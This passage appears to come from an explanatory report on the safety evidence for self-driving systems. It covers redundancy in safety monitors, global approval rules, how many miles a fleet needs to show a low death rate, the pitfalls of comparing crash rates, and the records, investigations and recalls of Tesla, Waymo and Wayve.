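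Separate hardware isn't enough to make two systems independent. Tesla's cars run copies of the network on two chips that cross-check each other, so one can take over if the other breaks, but two copies given the same images will make the same mistake. Different sensors can also share a weakness, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists sensors that perform poorly in similar situations among the ways a safety monitor can fail. *The Safety Shell* (2023) found a clear benefit from adding a third channel in simulated tests where the scene models of the first two both had faults.

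Some bad plans also stay within every measurable limit. A car that misreads a police officer's gesture may follow a smooth, legal path with no collision in the next few seconds. To reject that path, the checker would need to interpret the scene as well as the planner does, which may be why Waymo's checker includes learned reasoning.

### What approval rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), manufacturers must test their systems rigorously, have their safety management audited, monitor the vehicles in use, record data and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. These requirements do not rule out a single network, but convincing evidence of safety is harder to produce when nobody can test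 the parts separately.

A low average crash rate may not be enough. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) proposes that a system should fail no more often than human drivers and should also eliminate unreasonable risks. A car that always failed to see a motorcyclist lying in the road could meet the first condition, because the situation is rare, but not the second. Mobileye's *AV Safety* reports that the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for level 4 in May 2026.

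NVIDIA says Alpamayo's written explanations support safety work in line with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. The explanations can help engineers find faults, but engineers would need separate tests to show that the explanations control the driving.

Driver-assistance systems go through a different approval process. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), Tesla had begun offering its supervised system in the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania by June 2026, and EU member states may vote on 15 December on whether to approve it across the EU. The council objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that the decision would rest on a single national approval.

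Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject Tesla's self-driving software unless the company removes the software's ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). Tesla could do this without retraining the network by capping the speed in the network's plans, provided the car knows the correct limit. A demand to give cyclists more room would be harder to meet without retraining, because the car would have to detect the cyclist and find another safe path.

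## Judging the results on public roads

Deaths are the outcome that matters most on the road, and they are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record shows much. Americans had about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. If a driverless fleet had exactly that rate, r, its probability of covering n miles without a death would be about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet's true rate is lower, n has to be large enough to bring that probability down to 5%:

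n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

If r is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs to drive 250 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million.

The required mileage also rises when human drivers improve. The US death rate fell to 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), which raises the requirement to 273 million miles. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. At that rate, the requirement is 294 million miles.

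In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles needed to show a death rate below the human one. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that no company could prove its cars' safety by test driving before selling them.

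Injuries are much easier to judge. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet that injures nobody needs about 4 million miles by the same formula. Real fleets injure people and so need more miles, but a large robotaxi company can drive that many.

Retraining adds a further problem, because 250 million miles on last year's network are only indirect evidence about this year's.

### Why the published rates are hard to compare

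Takeover rates depend heavily on the road. PilotNet averaged about 500 km between takeovers on highways, while Wayve's 2019 car went 306 metres between them on city streets. Because the roads were so different, these figures are almost no help in judging which network was better.

The crash rate of a supervised system also depends on how many of the software's errors the driver catches. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, a car's software makes an error that would cause a crash if the driver didn't intervene, and the driver catches 99% of these errors. The car then crashes once every million miles. If a new version halves the errors, but drivers trust it more and catch only 97% of them, the car crashes once every 667,000 miles. The crash rate has risen by half even though the software has improved.

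Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare because their crashes are reported differently. About 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, according to NHTSA estimates that Waymo cites, while robotaxi companies have to report even minor contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of each vehicle by less than 1 mph.

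Comparing crash rates can also mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet of average drivers look about 70% worse than average.

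Location matters as much as any of this. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on the streets where it operates is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company could more than halve its apparent risk by moving its cars to Phoenix.

Outsiders often can't calculate a company's crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes to the federal database but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't.

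### Tesla

Tesla changed its Full Self-Driving software to an end-to-end network with version 12 in 2024. Most of the driving since then has been supervised, including the nearly 2 billion miles that Tesla reports for 2025. The calculation above doesn't apply to supervised miles, even though there are far more than 250 million of them, because a person was there to prevent deaths.

NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with this software on 9 October 2025. It had received 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, according to a Xinhua report in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026). The reports covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners also complained that the software failed to recognize traffic lights. The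 investigation is a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk.

Fifty-eight reports can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often. A driver who brakes in time for a red light the software missed usually has no reason to tell the regulator.

Deaths are also hard to assess, because public crash records may not show which Tesla system was on. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in which either Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. They question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted federal records. Autopilot is the older and simpler system, so a record that doesn't show which system was on isn't evidence for or against FSD's end-to-end network.

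Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service there. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The audit covers how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, not how the car drives. Tesla may have treated some of those standards as inapplicable.

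A second case, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA opened the case on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, so the speeding is still an allegation. The agency puts the number of robotaxis at about 1,000. Without their mileage, even a complete list of their crashes wouldn't give a crash rate.

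### Waymo

Waymo has the strongest published record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The rates below are crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
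| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Air bag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Even with so few crashes, the gap is too large to be due to chance. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even at the upper end the reduction would be about 85%.

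The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88, and make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. In some of these, a person presumably drove into the back of a Waymo, which better driving by the Waymo can only partly prevent.

The injury benchmark includes an upward adjustment for unreported crashes. Removing that adjustment would lower the human rate to about 2.56 and the reduction to about 74%. The air bag figures, which have no such adjustment, show a similar reduction.

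Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this explains very little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

Waymo did most of this analysis itself, but others can check it because the crash reports are public and the company publishes its mileage and methods. A journal published an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). IIHS also concluded that the cars crash less often than human drivers, although Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer in a section on research partners. The journalist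 Andrew Hawkins reported that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete.

The comparison leaves out freeways, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and covers cities with hardly any snow. It also doesn't list deaths separately because, according to Waymo, its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. That fits the calculation at the start of this section, in which 271 million miles would barely be enough even with no deaths.

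Some of Waymo's recent trouble has been on freeways, which the comparison omits. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

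Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. They cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo filed the first after its vehicles entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and the filing included no final remedy, as Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The second concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand.

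Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. NHTSA opened a query into that recall on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully installed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents, since the fleet kept growing and almost a year had passed, but it clearly didn't end the behaviour.

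Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

The lower injury rate still matters despite all this. A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still make mistakes that hardly any human would make, such as continuing along a closed freeway lane. Average crash rates are a poor way to find such mistakes, so regulators also look at individual incidents.

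### Wayve

Wayve has signed agreements and run test drives, but it has no comparable safety record. It has raised $2.8 billion, and in June 2026 it said that its system would drive Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network. Nissan plans to put the system in its Elgrand van in Japan during the year ending March 2028. Earlier in 2026, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, sat in the driver's seat while a Ford Mustang Mach-E drove itself through neighbourhoods in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Claims Journal. A demonstration shows only what the system can do on a chosen day. A carmaker's decision to buy is somewhat better evidence because its engineers have presumably seen private test results, though the decision also reflects a bet that the system will succeed commercially.

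Outside experts are cautious. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop, but says "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thinks it will take at least a decade to deploy driverless systems safely across the US.

### How much of this driving is imitation

These records would bear directly on imitation learning only if we knew how much of each system's driving came from it.

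| Company | What is known about imitation | What else shapes the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Trains on selected recordings of customers' driving | A learned simulator, and whatever rules and filters select the recordings |
| Waymo | Has published research on planners trained on its safety drivers' trips | Reinforcement learning, lidar, radar, detailed maps, a validation layer, and remote staff who answer the car's questions |
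| Wayve | Published a policy trained by conditional imitation in 2019 | A safety sub-system, and possibly other training methods |

No company in the table gives the proportions. Waymo's low injury rate is therefore good evidence for its whole system, including its sensors, maps and cautious choice of streets, but not evidence that imitation works or that imitation needed help from the other parts. Claims Journal quotes Waymo as saying, "End-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", but Waymo has not published crash rates for its cars without the extra layers.

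The investigations of Tesla are equally weak evidence against imitation, since its cars also differ from Waymo's in sensors, maps and, in most cases, human supervision. A fair test would change only the training method, which simulation studies can do but no public deployment has done.

### Failures with a known cause

A car's behaviour in a crash isn't enough to identify a fault in its training. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed Stephen Field, who was 82. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirm the car's driver assistance was on. The network may have learned to run stop signs by copying careless drivers, but the car may instead have failed to see the sign or misjudged where to stop, or the driver may have been pressing the accelerator. It also isn't clear whether Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was in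 use.

In a few cases, investigators or the companies have gone further.

In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother inside. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. If that finding stands, the crash is not evidence about how the network was trained, even though early suspicion fell on the software.

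Tesla's rolling stops came from a function that the company removed in its 2022 recall, although imitation would have been a natural explanation for them too.

Waymo issued its recall over manual traffic control after a collision involving one of its cars. The car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

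This last case is the closest of the three to a fault in the driving software, and imitation learning could have contributed. A policy that receives only the last second or two of video may lose track of an officer who steps behind a truck, and recordings of human driving would contain few examples to correct it. But a hand-written planner that responds only to what the sensors currently detect would make the same mistake. Waymo explained what triggered the failure but not which part of the system lost track of the officer.

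Tracing a driving failure to the network's training requires an experiment, such as NVIDIA's test of whether PilotNet was steering by distorted images. Crash investigators would similarly have to recreate the scene, change one suspected cue at a time, and retrain the network with different examples. Only the company that developed the system has the network and the training data, so outside investigators would need its cooperation.
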